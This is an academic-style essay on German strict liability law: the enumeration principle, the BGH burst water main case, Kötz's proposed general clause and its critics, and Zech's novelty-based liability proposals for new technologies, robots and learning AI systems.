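# A general clause of strict liability in German law and its use for AI

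## How German law assigns strict liability, and what it leaves out

German law has no general clause of strict liability. Such a clause would make people liable for harm from especially dangerous things or activities without proof of wrongdoing, and courts would apply it to dangers that the legislature had never listed. Scholars have argued for one since about 1970, including Hein Kötz in a 1981 report for the reform of the law of obligations, the part of civil law that covers contracts and compensation. The argument now also concerns artificial intelligence, because German statutes list specific sources of danger, such as trains, dogs and gas mains, and a machine that acts on its own may fit none of the existing categories.

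### Fault and permitted danger

In German law, a loss stays with the person who suffers it unless a rule shifts it to somebody else. *Außervertragliches Haftungsrecht*, a Universität des Saarlandes teaching text on liability outside contract, starts from this principle. The ordinary rule for shifting a loss is fault liability, which requires a breach of a duty of care and rests mainly on § 823 of the Civil Code (BGB). Under its first paragraph, a person who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay for the resulting damage. Negligence in accident cases depends largely on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. The first paragraph does not cover purely financial loss, such as the business a shopkeeper loses when somebody's carelessness closes the road. The shopkeeper can recover that loss only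 in special cases, for instance where the other person broke a statute meant to protect the shopkeeper.

Strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung) is liability for harm from a permitted but dangerous activity or thing, without proof that anyone did wrong. Helmrich's lecture on the legislature's responsibility for new liability rules, *Die Verantwortung des Gesetzgebers bei der Schaffung neuer Haftungstatbestände*, shows which elements of § 823 strict liability omits. Keeping an animal or running a vehicle or installation replaces the wrongful act. The catalogue of duties no longer applies, so the question of unlawfulness does not arise, and there is no wrongful act to which fault could attach. The victim must still prove the injury, and that it came from the danger typical of the animal or machine. The keeper of a horse or car is liable even though riding and driving are lawful, and a factory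 can be strictly liable for harm from emissions that stay within every limit in its permit.

Zech (2013) argues in *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien* that people whom an activity endangers can defend themselves against a concrete injury, but cannot forbid the lawful creation of the danger. In exchange, whoever creates the danger must pay for the resulting harm. The legislature imposes this liability only for a special danger (besondere Gefahr), one that goes beyond the ordinary risks of life. Road traffic qualifies because accidents are likely, nuclear power because an accident could be enormous, and genetic engineering because in 1990 nobody could judge the risk reliably.

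The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung schadensersatzrechtlicher Vorschriften* (1977), a bill to amend the law of damages, gives the legislature's reasons for strict liability. Modern life depends on some activities that no amount of care can fully control. Whoever knowingly creates such a danger should pay for the harm it causes, and is also best placed to judge the risk and insure against it.

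### The statutes

Zech surveys the statutes that concern technology. Together with the old liability for animals, they give eleven main sources of danger.

| Source of danger | Provision | First enacted | Who is liable | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | § 1 Liability Act (HaftPflG) | 1871 | Railway operator | Death, injury, property damage |
| Animals | § 833 BGB | 1896 | Keeper | Death, injury, property damage |
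| Motor vehicles | § 7 Road Traffic Act (StVG) | 1909 | Keeper | Death, injury, property damage |
| Aircraft | § 33 Air Traffic Act (LuftVG) | 1922 | Keeper | Death, injury and property damage outside the aircraft |
| Electricity and gas lines, later other pipelines | § 2 HaftPflG | 1943 | Holder of the installation | Death, injury, property damage |
| Water pollution | § 89 Water Resources Act (WHG) | 1957 | Polluter, or operator of the leaking installation | Any resulting damage, even purely financial |
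| Nuclear plants | § 25 Atomic Energy Act (AtomG) with the Paris Convention | 1959 | Operator | Nuclear damage, chiefly to people and property |
| Medicines | § 84 Medicines Act (AMG) | 1976 | Company that markets the drug | Death and more than trivial injury |
| Mining | §§ 114 ff. Federal Mining Act (BBergG) | 1980 | Mining company | Death, injury, property damage |
| Genetic engineering | § 32 Genetic Engineering Act (GenTG) | 1990 | Operator, including whoever markets the organism | Death, injury, property damage |
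| Environmental effects of listed installations | § 1 Environmental Liability Act (UmwHG) | 1990 | Holder of the installation | Death, injury, property damage |

Most of these provisions have exceptions. In a typical one, from the University of Texas School of Law's *Liability Act 1978* (1978), an English translation of the HaftPflG, the railway is not liable if force majeure caused the accident. For animals that serve the keeper's trade or livelihood, § 833 BGB only presumes fault, which the keeper can disprove.

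Many of the statutes also cap damages. The railway liability of 1871 had no cap, but in 1909 the legislators drafting the motor vehicle law concluded that keepers could insure themselves at reasonable cost only if the law fixed a maximum. They set it at 50,000 marks for the death or injury of one person. Caps followed for railways in 1923 and for electricity and gas in 1943. A victim whose loss exceeds the cap has to prove fault under § 823 to recover the rest.

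### The enumeration principle and the burst water main

This list follows what German lawyers call the enumeration principle, under which strict liability exists only where the legislature has named the source of danger. Helmrich defends the method, arguing that a person who must pay without fault should at least be able to tell from the provision that it applies to him. The drawback of that clarity can be seen in the judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof (Germany's Federal Court of Justice) of 25 January 1971, *BGHZ 55, 229*.

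The claimant ran a timber business below the town's main water pipe. In November 1965 the pipe broke and the water damaged his premises. He relied on § 836 BGB, which makes the possessor of land liable for the collapse of structures on it by presuming fault, unless the possessor proves that he took proper care. The town replied that the pipe broke because of a flaw in the material, which the manufacturer had found only afterwards, with precision instruments. The regional court accepted this and dismissed the claim. The appeal court found for the claimant on a different ground, treating the flood as an interference with property by a public authority, akin to expropriation.

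The Bundesgerichtshof set the appeal judgment aside. Expropriation requires an official measure that itself directly harms the property, and the town had laid and maintained a pipe, which caused damage only when something else went wrong. The court also refused to accept a general strict liability of public bodies for the dangers they create, as it had a little earlier in a case about faulty traffic lights.

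The remaining option was an analogy to § 1a of the liability statute of the time, which covered electricity and gas lines. The judges had good reasons to extend it to water pipes. Ministry drafts of 1958, 1961 and 1967 had proposed new heads of strict liability, and the judges agreed that the need for it had long been recognised for water pipes. They also conceded that a refusal would leave many victims with nothing, since pipes usually break because of internal flaws that nobody could have detected when laying them or through reasonable checks later. They still refused, because strict liability is a list of exceptions to the fault principle. A danger missing from the list is therefore not a gap for judges to fill, and adding a wholly new entry is a task that the constitution reserves to the legislature. The judges also saw no breach of the constitutional guarantee of equality, because one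 could reasonably rate water as less dangerous than electricity or gas.

The timber merchant could still win, because the court sent the case back for a decision under § 836. But given the court's own account of how pipes break, the town had a good chance of proving that it had taken care.

The legislature later closed this gap. The 1977 bill cites the judgment and proposes to end results that many had found unfair. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (1977) records the legal committee's unanimous support for extending strict liability to all lines and pipes for electricity, gases, vapours and liquids from 1 January 1978. The present text, in gesetze.legal's *§ 2 HaftPflG*, makes the holder of such an installation liable for death, injury and property damage. The change came almost seven years after the judgment and about twenty after the first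 ministry draft, and it did not apply to earlier accidents. Kötz and others emphasised such delays in arguing for a general clause.

The reform shows the difficulty of listing strict liabilities one by one, since each new entry closely resembles cases that are not on the list and the legislature has to stop somewhere. The drafters left out open ditches and canals. They also left out the factories that produce the substances in the pipes, because they would then have had to ask why other factories with dangerous products or methods should escape strict liability.

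### Risks that nobody could have known

A development risk (Entwicklungsrisiko) is a risk that could not be recognised, given the state of science and technology, when the harmful act was done. Fault liability does not cover it, because it is not negligent to overlook a risk that no expert could have recognised. This makes it a harder case than the burst water pipe, since it was well known in 1965 that pipes burst, even if nobody could have found the flaw in that one.

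According to Zech, the older statutes on railways, energy, motor vehicles and aircraft cover development risks without much discussion, because they dealt with familiar machines from the outset. The newer statutes were written largely to cover these risks. The legislature wrote § 84 AMG in response to thalidomide (sold in Germany as Contergan), a sedative that caused severe malformations in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The mining, genetic engineering and environmental statutes followed its example. Zech traces the last two, both from 1990, partly to doubt whether science could reliably identify risks at all. When the legislature authorises a technology on incomplete knowledge, strict liability makes those who use the technology, rather than chance victims, bear the cost of risks the legislature did not know about.

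The medicines statute shows that the legislature made this choice deliberately. A company is liable for a drug's harmful effects even if nobody could have discovered them when the drug came on the market, but its liability for a misleading package leaflet depends on the state of medical knowledge at the time. The legislature also removed, for genetically engineered products, the exemption for development risks that ordinary product liability law allows.

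These statutes, however, cover unknown risks only from known sources. The legislature had considered drugs, so a drug company pays even for a side effect that no one had imagined. If the legislature has not considered a technology, the law covers neither the technology nor its risks, and Zech accordingly finds the gaps where technologies are new.

### Duties of care as a substitute

Until the legislature acts, courts develop duties of care (Verkehrspflichten) under § 823 BGB, which require people to take reasonable precautions against harming others. These duties matter most where the harm is indirect. Someone who stores chemicals has not yet injured anybody, but if the chemicals leak because he neglected a precaution that the courts expect, his conduct is unlawful and he is liable. Judges can create or tighten such a duty in the next case, so they can react to a new technology much faster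 than the legislature.

Courts can require more than the public authorities do. Helmrich discusses a Bundesgerichtshof decision on emissions from a cupola furnace, which melts iron. The judges held that an operator who keeps to the official emission values is normally not at fault, but may have additional duties because of local conditions. Helmrich objects that the state then permits an emission and also treats it as wrongful. Strict liability avoids this contradiction because it does not depend on wrongfulness.

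Zech identifies two limits to the method. One is that a court can only require precautions against a risk that somebody has discovered, and discovery takes research and time, even if the court acts quickly. Producers have a duty to monitor their products after sale, which helps once the first injuries have revealed a danger but does not help the people who suffer those injuries.

The other limit arises when courts impose duties that nobody can meet. If the standard of care is so high that every accident is a breach, the result resembles strict liability. But a breach of duty is unlawful, and German law allows people threatened by unlawful conduct to have it stopped, by analogy with § 1004 BGB. An impossible standard therefore works as a ban on the activity. This defeats the purpose of strict liability, which is to allow a useful but dangerous activity while requiring those who carry it on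 to pay for the harm it causes.

To hold the town liable for a breach of duty in the water main case, for example, a court would have had to require it to find a flaw that only the factory's precision instruments revealed. No town could examine a whole buried network that way, so such a duty, taken literally, would have forbidden the town to supply water.

### A robot in a shopping arcade

A delivery robot carrying parcels at walking pace might knock down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist, even though the company operating it has taken due care. The closest statute is § 7 StVG on motor vehicles, but the legislature has exempted vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h since 1909. It originally wanted to avoid burdening early motor transport and believed that slow lorries were hardly more dangerous than horse-drawn carts. The 1977 bill would have abolished the exemption, but the legal committee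 restored it with the votes of the CDU/CSU, against those of the SPD and FDP, mainly out of concern for builders and farmers. Later rules on autonomous driving may bring some robots on public roads back under § 7, so this example assumes that the robot works in a private shopping arcade and that § 7 does not apply.

The pedestrian can rely only on § 823 BGB. It is easy to prove that the pedestrian's wrist is broken and that the robot caused the injury. But the company itself only sent the robot out, which is lawful, so the pedestrian must also prove that the company neglected a duty of care. In practice, the pedestrian must name a precaution, such as a lower speed or an attendant at busy hours, and show that a reasonable operator would have taken it and that it would have prevented the fall. The company must also have been able to foresee the danger. The legal committee of 1977 thought it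 unreasonable to expect victims of complicated pipelines to prove fault, and fault is about as hard to prove for a pedestrian who has never seen the robot's software or maintenance records.

The BGB's presumptions of fault do not help the pedestrian. § 836 applies only to structures attached to land. § 831 presumes that an employer is at fault when an employee unlawfully injures someone, but here no employee did anything unlawful. A claim against the robot's producer would require a defect in the product. If the operator took due care, the claim against him fails and the pedestrian bears the loss. If a pet dog had caused the same fall, its keeper would be liable under § 833 even if he had taken due care.

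## Kötz's general clause and the objections to it

Kötz, a specialist in comparative law, argued in his 1970 article *Haftung für besondere Gefahr* ("Liability for Special Danger") for a general clause that would let courts impose strict liability for a special danger without waiting for the legislature to name it. He returned to the subject in his 1981 report.

### The case for a clause

Kötz began by observing, in a passage of his 1970 article that Zech quotes, that the German strict liabilities, in the order in which they came into force, closely follow the development of transport and energy technology, but with a delay. He called this delay a phase shift (Phasenverschiebung), and later writers call it a legal lag. For example, the legislature extended strict liability to gas and electricity lines only in 1943, long after Germany had these networks.

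A legislature that deals with one industry or one accident at a time also tends to treat similar dangers differently. *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (Mayrhofer, 2023) collects complaints about this. Dieter Medicus called the result a rank growth, and Gerhard Wagner, who continues Kötz's textbook on tort law, finds that liability regimes differ inexplicably in cases that deserve the same treatment. The rule on animals, for example, treats the keeper of a pet dog more strictly than a farmer with a sheepdog. Kötz recommended in 1981 that the legislature abolish the farmer's exception.

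Mayrhofer would keep the distinction between pets and working animals but make it clearer. She thinks that the danger from domestic animals is not large enough by itself to justify strict liability, but that pet keepers should still be strictly liable because the public gains nothing from their pets. It is therefore debatable whether the two dogs pose similar dangers that the law treats differently, since the answer depends on whether one considers only the bite or also the animal's usefulness.

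Finally, Kötz argued that courts face difficult problems until a statute is passed. In his 1981 report, he acknowledged that duties of care reduce these problems, but they would hardly have helped with the burst water main. A general clause would let a court base liability on the danger itself, instead of having to think of a precaution and then call the defendant careless for omitting it.

These points count against the existing list, but a general clause is not the only remedy. Courts could extend the statutes by analogy, as the timber merchant had asked. The usual objection is that the statutes' caps and exceptions differ too much for courts to derive a common rule from them. Helmut Koziol, an Austrian tort lawyer, replied in 1975 that a court could at least apply the mildest of the statutes. Ernst von Caemmerer wanted several broadly drafted provisions, each of which courts could extend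 by analogy. A general clause would have to be better than these more modest reforms as well as the existing list.

The scope of Kötz's 1981 clause depends on its wording. Zech and, in her discussion of the enumeration principle, Mayrhofer both cite the report without quoting the clause. It is unclear from their references what exactly would have triggered liability, who would have been liable, which defences and caps would have applied, and whether the clause would have replaced or supplemented the existing statutes. The 1970 article cannot answer these questions, since Kötz may have changed his mind in the eleven years between the two texts.

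### Which dangers would count

Supporters of reform disagreed about what should trigger liability. To see how much this matters, suppose that in 1985, five years before the Genetic Engineering Act, a firm sprays a potato field with a genetically modified bacterium to protect it from frost. The bacterium spreads to a neighbouring nursery and kills the seedlings. The firm took every precaution that experts then recommended, so the nursery has no claim for negligence under § 823 BGB.

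Von Caemmerer's 1971 proposal covered two main groups of technical risks. The first was machines and engines, especially means of transport. The second was installations and businesses that use, store or transmit electricity, gas, high pressure, or substances that are highly poisonous, corrosive, flammable, radioactive or similarly dangerous. The firm's sprayer is a machine, but the harm had nothing to do with its engine or movement. The nursery would have to argue that the bacterium resembles a poison or an acid. A court could accept that, but in 1985 the firm could reply that nobody had shown the bacterium to be dangerous at all.

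In 1970 Kötz restricted liability to embodied dangers, which come from a physical thing, installation or substance, and von Caemmerer did the same a year later. French and Italian law have a comparable liability for things in a person's custody. In 1975 Regina Ogorek proposed a similar rule for Germany, under which anyone who, in their own interest, exposes the public to a special danger through an installation, a business or the possession of a substance should pay for the harm that danger causes. Ogorek's rule fits the nursery case better, because the firm possessed the bacterium, which is a physical thing. But the firm no longer possessed it when the seedlings died, and the dangerous step was releasing the bacterium. Zech objects that German law has already abandoned the restriction to embodied dangers. The statutes on water, mining and genetic engineering attach liability to conduct,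 and a new technology may cause harm through conduct alone.

Erwin Deutsch referred instead to technical risks. His examples were high speed, the accumulation and transmission of energy, and fissile or radiating material, none of which the bacterium involves. Other writers had made energy the test, but Zech replies that genetic engineering is dangerous without large amounts of it. Deutsch's list was only illustrative, so a court could still hold that modifying a bacterium is a technical risk. The nursery would then win, but the court would have to explain why somebody injured by an ordinary power drill should not win too.

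Michael Will's clause of 1980 is the widest. In the version that Helmrich reproduces, the holder of a "source of heightened danger" must pay if that source kills or injures a person or damages a thing. Soviet and East German civil law already used the expression. Will follows an approach that the Austrian scholar Walter Wilburg had developed by 1941, in which the judge weighs how likely the harm is, how severe it could be and, on later accounts, how well anyone can assess the risk. A high value on one factor can make up for a low one on another. A judge who gives much weight to uncertainty could find for the nursery, although nobody in 1985 could have shown that harm was likely, while another judge could decide that a danger nobody has demonstrated is not a heightened one.

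Will's clause therefore gives the nursery its best chance of compensation. But when the firm is deciding whether to spray, this clause also makes it hardest to predict what damage the firm may have to pay for.

### Legal certainty

Critics have made this objection for as long as the proposals have existed. Zech lists Lühn in 1971, Rudolf Lukes in 1983 and Wolfgang Zöllner in 2001 as critics who thought that nobody could clearly define a special or heightened danger. Geisendoerfer (1989) describes how strict liability could turn into liability for merely having caused harm if the law cannot define which activities are especially dangerous. This worry is realistic because a court considers whether an activity is especially dangerous only after an accident, when almost any activity looks more dangerous than it did before.

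Mayrhofer tests the general clause on animals. A judge would have to decide whether a dog that bit someone is especially dangerous or is normally peaceful. There may be no record of how the dog behaved in similar situations, and even experts know little about the behaviour of some animals, such as bees. If the dog is known to have bitten before, its keeper must already take great care, so he will usually be liable for negligence. If not, the judge will probably look at the species and whether the animal is useful, which are roughly the distinctions § 833 BGB already makes. The clause would therefore change few results but make every result harder to predict.

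One reply is that fault liability is no clearer. § 823 BGB does not list the precautions that people must take, and Zech points out that courts specify them case by case and after the event, so nobody can work out definite duties in advance. This is true, but a business that is unsure of its duties of care can largely protect itself by being more careful. That does not help a business that is unsure whether a general clause applies to it, because if the clause does apply, the business is liable however careful it was. It can only insure, do less of the activity or give it up.

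Another reply is that courts would gradually clarify the clause, as they have clarified § 823. The first defendants would bear the cost, and different courts might meanwhile classify the same danger differently, so a general clause can create the unequal treatment it is supposed to remove. Dietz, who defended the enumeration principle in 2006, also raised the constitutional question of whether the legislature must make so important a decision itself.

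Mayrhofer's test is the most useful way to weigh these points. She thinks the enumeration principle is generally justified, but would consider a general clause, perhaps limited to one field, where the legislature cannot keep up with developments. In that situation, the list may cause more unequal treatment than inconsistent judges would. The test does not support a clause for animals, because their dangers have long been known. The same would be true of railways and gas mains, so the case for a clause is strongest for technologies that change quickly.

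### Insurance, consent and rules made to fit

Helmrich objected to Will's clause because the wider a provision is, the harder it is to calculate the possible losses and to insure them privately. If private insurance fails, pressure grows for public funds that compensate victims collectively. Helmrich wanted to keep strict liability as a claim by one person against another, so he insisted on a precise description of the danger.

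Zech answers the insurance problem with caps, which limit the insurer's exposure even where the risk is hard to estimate. The legislators of 1909 reasoned the same way about motor vehicles. But a cap only limits what the insurer may have to pay for one accident. The insurer also needs some idea of how many accidents there will be, and for a new technology nobody has that information.

The law on water pollution offers some evidence of how far a broad provision can reach. It makes any polluter strictly liable, without listing substances or industries. Surveying environmental liability in *Die Beurteilung der Regierungsvorschläge aus rechtswissenschaftlicher Sicht*, Diederichsen (1989) found that the Bundesgerichtshof's decisions under this provision dealt mainly with dead trout in fish ponds. Diederichsen was complaining that the provision did little for the environment, but his finding also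 suggests that broad wording need not lead to a large number of claims. The comparison is imperfect because the water statute at least specifies the medium it covers, while Will's clause does not.

Helmrich also argues that, while scholars may dismiss public acceptance as a non-legal consideration, a democratic legislature is not free to do so. A general clause would also be an act of parliament, but no particular industry would know from a debate about heightened danger that it should take part, as gas suppliers would from a debate about gas mains. Mayrhofer similarly values the legislative process because both laypeople and experts can contribute to it, and because it prevents a hasty decision that a new risk is special.

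She also points out that the legislature can adapt the exceptions and maximum amounts of each liability to its subject. A single clause would need a single set of defences, and a draft from Austria shows how difficult it is to choose them. Its § 1304 would have made people liable for a "source of high danger", but would have excluded or reduced the liability if the thing was free of defects and the defendant had taken the greatest possible care. The burst water main would still have led to full liability, because the pipe was flawed. But the draft would have limited liability for accidents without any defect or carelessness, which is where victims most need strict liability.

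This objection is strong against a clause that replaces the existing statutes but much weaker against one that supplements them. If the special statutes remained in force and took priority, cars and medicines would keep their own rules, and the general clause would apply only where fault liability would otherwise apply.

### General clauses abroad

American courts have long experience with a clause of this kind. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a non-binding summary of the law that many courts follow, imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The second condition keeps the clause narrow by excluding activities such as ordinary driving, which the German list includes. The American experience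 thus gives little support to the fear that a general clause must lead to liability for everything.

American case law confirms that the boundary of strict liability is hard to predict. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), the Supreme Court of Washington applied strict liability to the transport of petrol by road, after a tank trailer broke loose and the spilled fuel burned a driver to death. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a manufacturer that had shipped a toxic and flammable chemical by rail, because reasonable care could have prevented the leak. One can reconcile the decisions, since the defendants in *Siegler* were transporting the fuel themselves, while American Cyanamid had handed its chemical to a railway. But a company that sends dangerous goods by lorry would still struggle to predict which decision applied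 to it.

Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the 1990 opinion, has also observed that courts tend to apply the American label to new activities, such as reservoirs in England or ballooning in early nineteenth-century America. He reasons that people have little experience making a new activity safe, so care alone may not prevent accidents, and that good substitutes probably exist, since everyone managed without the activity until recently. It may therefore be best to do less of it until people have learned more. This supports Kötz's view that courts with a general clause can respond to a new danger before the legislature does.

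European versions have been tested much less. Article 5:101 of the Principles of European Tort Law, model rules that a group of scholars published in 2005, largely adopts the American test. It applies only where no special rule already imposes strict liability, so it is a supplement of the kind described above. But the Principles are not binding law, and there is no body of judgments on how the article would work.

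Switzerland came closer to legislation. In 2000 its government consulted on an official preliminary draft that would have made anyone carrying on an especially dangerous activity strictly liable. To reduce the uncertainty, the draft would have required courts to assume such a danger in particular where a statute already imposed strict liability for a comparable risk. That would have helped the timber merchant, whose water main resembled the gas and electricity lines on the German list, but probably not the nursery, since no statute in 1985 covered anything like the bacterium. The government abandoned the reform in 2009. Swiss scholars included a similar clause in a private draft code in 2013, but that has not become law either.

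### What became of the proposal

According to Diederichsen, the debate in Germany began before the Second World War, resumed in the late 1960s and then petered out. It returned as a debate about environmental liability after a fire in November 1986 at a site of the chemical company Sandoz in Basel. In March 1987 the federal government promised to extend strict liability beyond water pollution. The justice and environment ministries both wanted to extend it to environmental harm, but they disagreed so much about the details that they gave up the plan for a joint report and produced separate ones.

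Toepfer (1989), in *Schlußvortrag*, argued as environment minister that regulatory requirements inevitably lag behind technical development, in almost the same words Kötz had used in 1970. He was arguing for better environmental liability, and the legislature responded only in that field. The Environmental Liability Act of 1990 covers only the installations it lists. It therefore added another specific case to the list of strict liabilities, although the complaint had applied to the list as a whole.

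The reform of the law of obligations, for which Kötz had written his report, took effect in 2002. It changed the rules on limitation periods, breach of contract and sales, but introduced no general clause of strict liability. The law of damages was reformed separately in the same year. The bill for that reform, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung schadensersatzrechtlicher Vorschriften*, continued to regulate strict liabilities individually, starting with the liability for medicines in § 84 AMG. In 2023 Mayrhofer still described the creation of new strict liabilities as a monopoly of the legislature.

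## Zech's proposals for new technologies and AI

Zech, who then taught private law in Basel, proposed in 2013 that anyone who makes economic use of a new technology should be strictly liable for the harm it causes. He shared Kötz's complaint that the legislature reacts too late, but he did not want courts to decide what counts as a special danger. In his later work on robots and AI he proposed narrower rules.

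### Why novelty is the trigger

Zech accepts special danger as a reason for passing a statute, because parliament can decide in advance whether to forbid a dangerous activity or make those who benefit from it pay for the harm. He finds special danger too uncertain as a test for courts, and he rejects a clause for "dangerous technologies" for the same reason.

Zech argues that more concrete tests, such as the use of energy, fail because nobody can predict which feature will make the next technology dangerous. A legislature can know only that all future technologies will be new and that people will not have used them long enough to know their risks. He treats this ignorance as a danger in itself and calls it the risk of innovation or progress.

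Novelty also needs a definition, and Zech turns to patent law, which has long had to define new technologies. Patent law applies to single steps of innovation. An invention in this sense is an instruction for using the forces of nature, and it is new if the public did not yet have access to it. One could instead name whole fields, as the legislature did with nuclear power and genetic engineering, and treat each field as new until researchers have studied its risks, but Zech finds this too vague.

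### The draft clause

Under Zech's draft, if a novel technology harms life, body or property, the "economic user" must pay for the damage. This liability ends 20 years after the technology first became known to the public. The draft defines technology as any instruction for action that achieves a causally foreseeable result (*kausal übersehbarer Erfolg*).

The list of protected interests excludes purely financial loss. The victim must prove that the technology caused the injury, because Zech deliberately leaves out any presumption of causation. He accepts that the clause will therefore not cover harm from diffuse sources, and that the time limit excludes illnesses that take decades to appear. The legislature would have to deal with these harms once it knew about them. The draft contains no cap on damages, although Zech relies on caps elsewhere in the article to make the risk insurable.

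The economic user is anyone who applies the technology commercially or licenses it to others. A scientist who only develops and publishes it is not liable, since this would impose liability for doing science and the scientist has not yet profited. A patent infringer is liable like a licensee. Consumers are exempt because they gain little from the invention and have little influence over its risks. Similarly, private, non-commercial use does not infringe a patent under patent law. Zech also points to the Genetic Engineering Act, which holds the company that markets modified seed liable, but not the farmer who sows it.

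The 20-year period matches the maximum term of a patent. A patent gives the inventor the benefits of a new technology for that time, and Zech argues that whoever receives the benefits should also bear the risks. The two periods need not coincide exactly, because a patent runs from the application and the liability from publication. The liability also does not depend on an actual patent. For example, the law refuses patents for inventions whose use would offend public morals, and it would be odd to exempt their users from liability for that reason. Since the period starts only when the technology becomes public, companies would also have a reason to publish.

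One of Zech's examples is the electronic cigarette, whose health risks were still unclear in 2013. The patent application became public in early 2006. If the liability period started then, manufacturers would have been strictly liable until early 2026 if a victim could prove that the device caused the illness.

The draft's weakness is that it sets no threshold of danger. A new kind of corkscrew is a novel technology, so a company selling it would be strictly liable for a cut hand, while a company selling an older and more dangerous model would not. Zech justifies strict liability by pointing to risks that nobody can assess, but the risks of a corkscrew are easy to assess. Patent law requires an inventive step, which excludes obvious changes to existing products, but the draft has no such requirement. Zech thus makes the clause more predictable by extending it to many things that his own argument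 does not cover.

### Activity level and knowledge

In his economic argument, Zech distinguishes how carefully people carry out an activity from how much of it they do, which economists call the activity level. Fault liability encourages people to take due care. Once they have done so, they have no financial reason to consider the harm that still occurs, so they may do too much of the activity.

Suppose a company cleans office buildings with a new climbing robot. Each week it does ten jobs on towers, where other methods are expensive, and thirty on low buildings. After paying all its costs, including every precaution a court would require, it earns €400 per job on towers and €90 per job on low buildings. Despite the precautions, the robot falls in one job out of 1,000 and causes €150,000 of damage on average, so the expected harm is €150 per job.

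Under fault liability, the company pays nothing for these accidents because it has taken due care, so it does all forty jobs. Under strict liability, each job on a low building brings in €90 but costs €150 in expected damages, so the company cleans only the towers.

| Rule | Jobs per week | Profit before accident costs | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | 40 | €6,700 | €6,000 | €700 |
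| Strict liability | 10 | €4,000 | €1,500 | €2,500 |
| Strict liability with a better sensor | 40 | €5,900 | €2,000 | €3,900 |

The net benefit counts the company's profit and the victims' losses, but not what customers gain beyond the price they pay. On these figures, society is better off if the company takes fewer jobs. A court could in theory reach the same result by treating work on low buildings as careless, but it would need to know the company's profits and accident rate. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the company, which knows more about both. Zech describes this as the state delegating the assessment of risk.

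The last row of the table covers a precaution that only the company knows about. Its engineers could build a sensor that costs €20 per job and reduces expected harm from €150 to €50. No judge has heard of the sensor, so no duty of care requires it, and under fault liability it would only reduce profits. Under strict liability, the company would spend €20 per job on the sensor and save an expected €100 in damages, which makes the low buildings worth cleaning again.

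The argument holds only if the company can pay. In his 2020 paper *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, Zech warns that a business could run its risky activities through a company with too little capital. He would require either liability insurance or proof of sufficient funds.

### Responding to an unknown risk

Some legal economists, including Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, object that liability for development risks cannot influence behaviour, because people cannot respond to unknown risks. Zech replies that the user of a new technology knows at least that it is new. Knowledge of risk comes in degrees, and someone who knows that a technology is largely untested can wait, do research or proceed with great caution. He cites Koziol's remark that such liability is defensible if people can at least recognise that they cannot identify the risks.

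This reply is partly convincing. The cleaning company could test its robot on an empty building before using it above a pavement, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so. But until the company knows the accident rate, it cannot work out that jobs on low buildings lose €60 each, so it might give up safe work or continue unsafe work. Zech concedes that the user of a new technology cannot reliably find the best activity level.

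Schäfer and Ott object that liability would hardly have led the operator of a public building containing asbestos to investigate, because people long considered the material harmless. Zech answers that this objection fails where people can recognise the risk at least in the abstract. With a familiar material, people lack even this abstract awareness, so his argument supports liability for new technologies much better than liability for every unknown risk.

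Critics also fear that companies will not innovate if they must pay for accidents while competitors copy their products and take the profits. Zech replies that patents prevent such copying. However, patents do not protect a company from a competitor who solves the same problem by different means, so some innovators would still bear the risk without the profit.

### The 2016 chapter on robots

In a 2016 chapter on civil liability for robots, Zech distinguishes automated robots, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which change their own rules by learning. He considers it generally lawful to sell and use automated robots, but he thinks that selling or using an autonomous robot is normally a breach of duty under existing law, because nobody can yet assess or control its behaviour. He makes exceptions for robots in enclosed spaces or under expert supervision, so that testing remains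 possible. He suggests that, for a transitional period, manufacturers should let a robot's behaviour change only through updates that people have checked.

If parliament permitted autonomous robots in public, fault liability would no longer cover accidents that happen despite due care. Zech compares strict liability for manufacturers, strict liability for operators with compulsory insurance, and a public accident insurance. He leans towards operator liability because the same system has worked for cars.

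The chapter contains no proposal for a general clause based on special danger. Zech mentions his 2013 clause only briefly, saying that it would have a similar result to manufacturers' liability because the main economic user of a robot is the company that sells it. He also notes that Kötz and Wagner's textbook favours an overall analogy to the existing strict liabilities, though the courts refuse to draw one.

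Zech's preference for making operators liable is hard to reconcile with his doubt, elsewhere in the chapter, that the rule on animals suits robots. He reasons that a keeper can influence an animal, while a consumer with an autonomous robot can do little except decide whether to use it. That is also a reason against making such a consumer liable under a new statute.

### Does the 2013 definition cover learning systems?

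Zech assumed in 2016 that his earlier clause would cover robots, but he did not apply its definition of technology to robots that learn. The answer below is therefore an analysis of the clause's wording, not his own view.

The phrase "causally foreseeable result" comes from patent law, where the Bundesgerichtshof used it in 1969 to define a technical invention in a case about breeding red doves. The phrase suits conventional software, whose programmer knows every rule the system follows. Zech (2020) explains in *Risiken digitaler Systeme* that the developer of a learning system no longer knows all the rules, because the system derives some of them from data. The developer can set limits and the person who trains the system can influence it, but neither can predict everything it will do.

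Suppose a warehouse robot learns to take a shortcut through a doorway and knocks over a visitor. If "result" means what the robot does on a particular occasion, the manufacturer can argue that the result was not foreseeable and that the robot is therefore not a technology. The clause would then exclude learning robots because of the unpredictability that makes them dangerous.

A court should reject that reading. The result in the definition is what the instruction is supposed to achieve, such as moving boxes across a warehouse, and the manufacturer can foresee that well enough. One of Zech's examples from 2013 also depends on reading "result" this way. Manufacturers add tiny silver particles to textiles and household appliances to kill bacteria. That result is predictable, but the effects on human health were still uncertain. The wider reading is harder to apply to a household robot that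 does many different tasks and keeps learning after its sale, since it has no single intended result.

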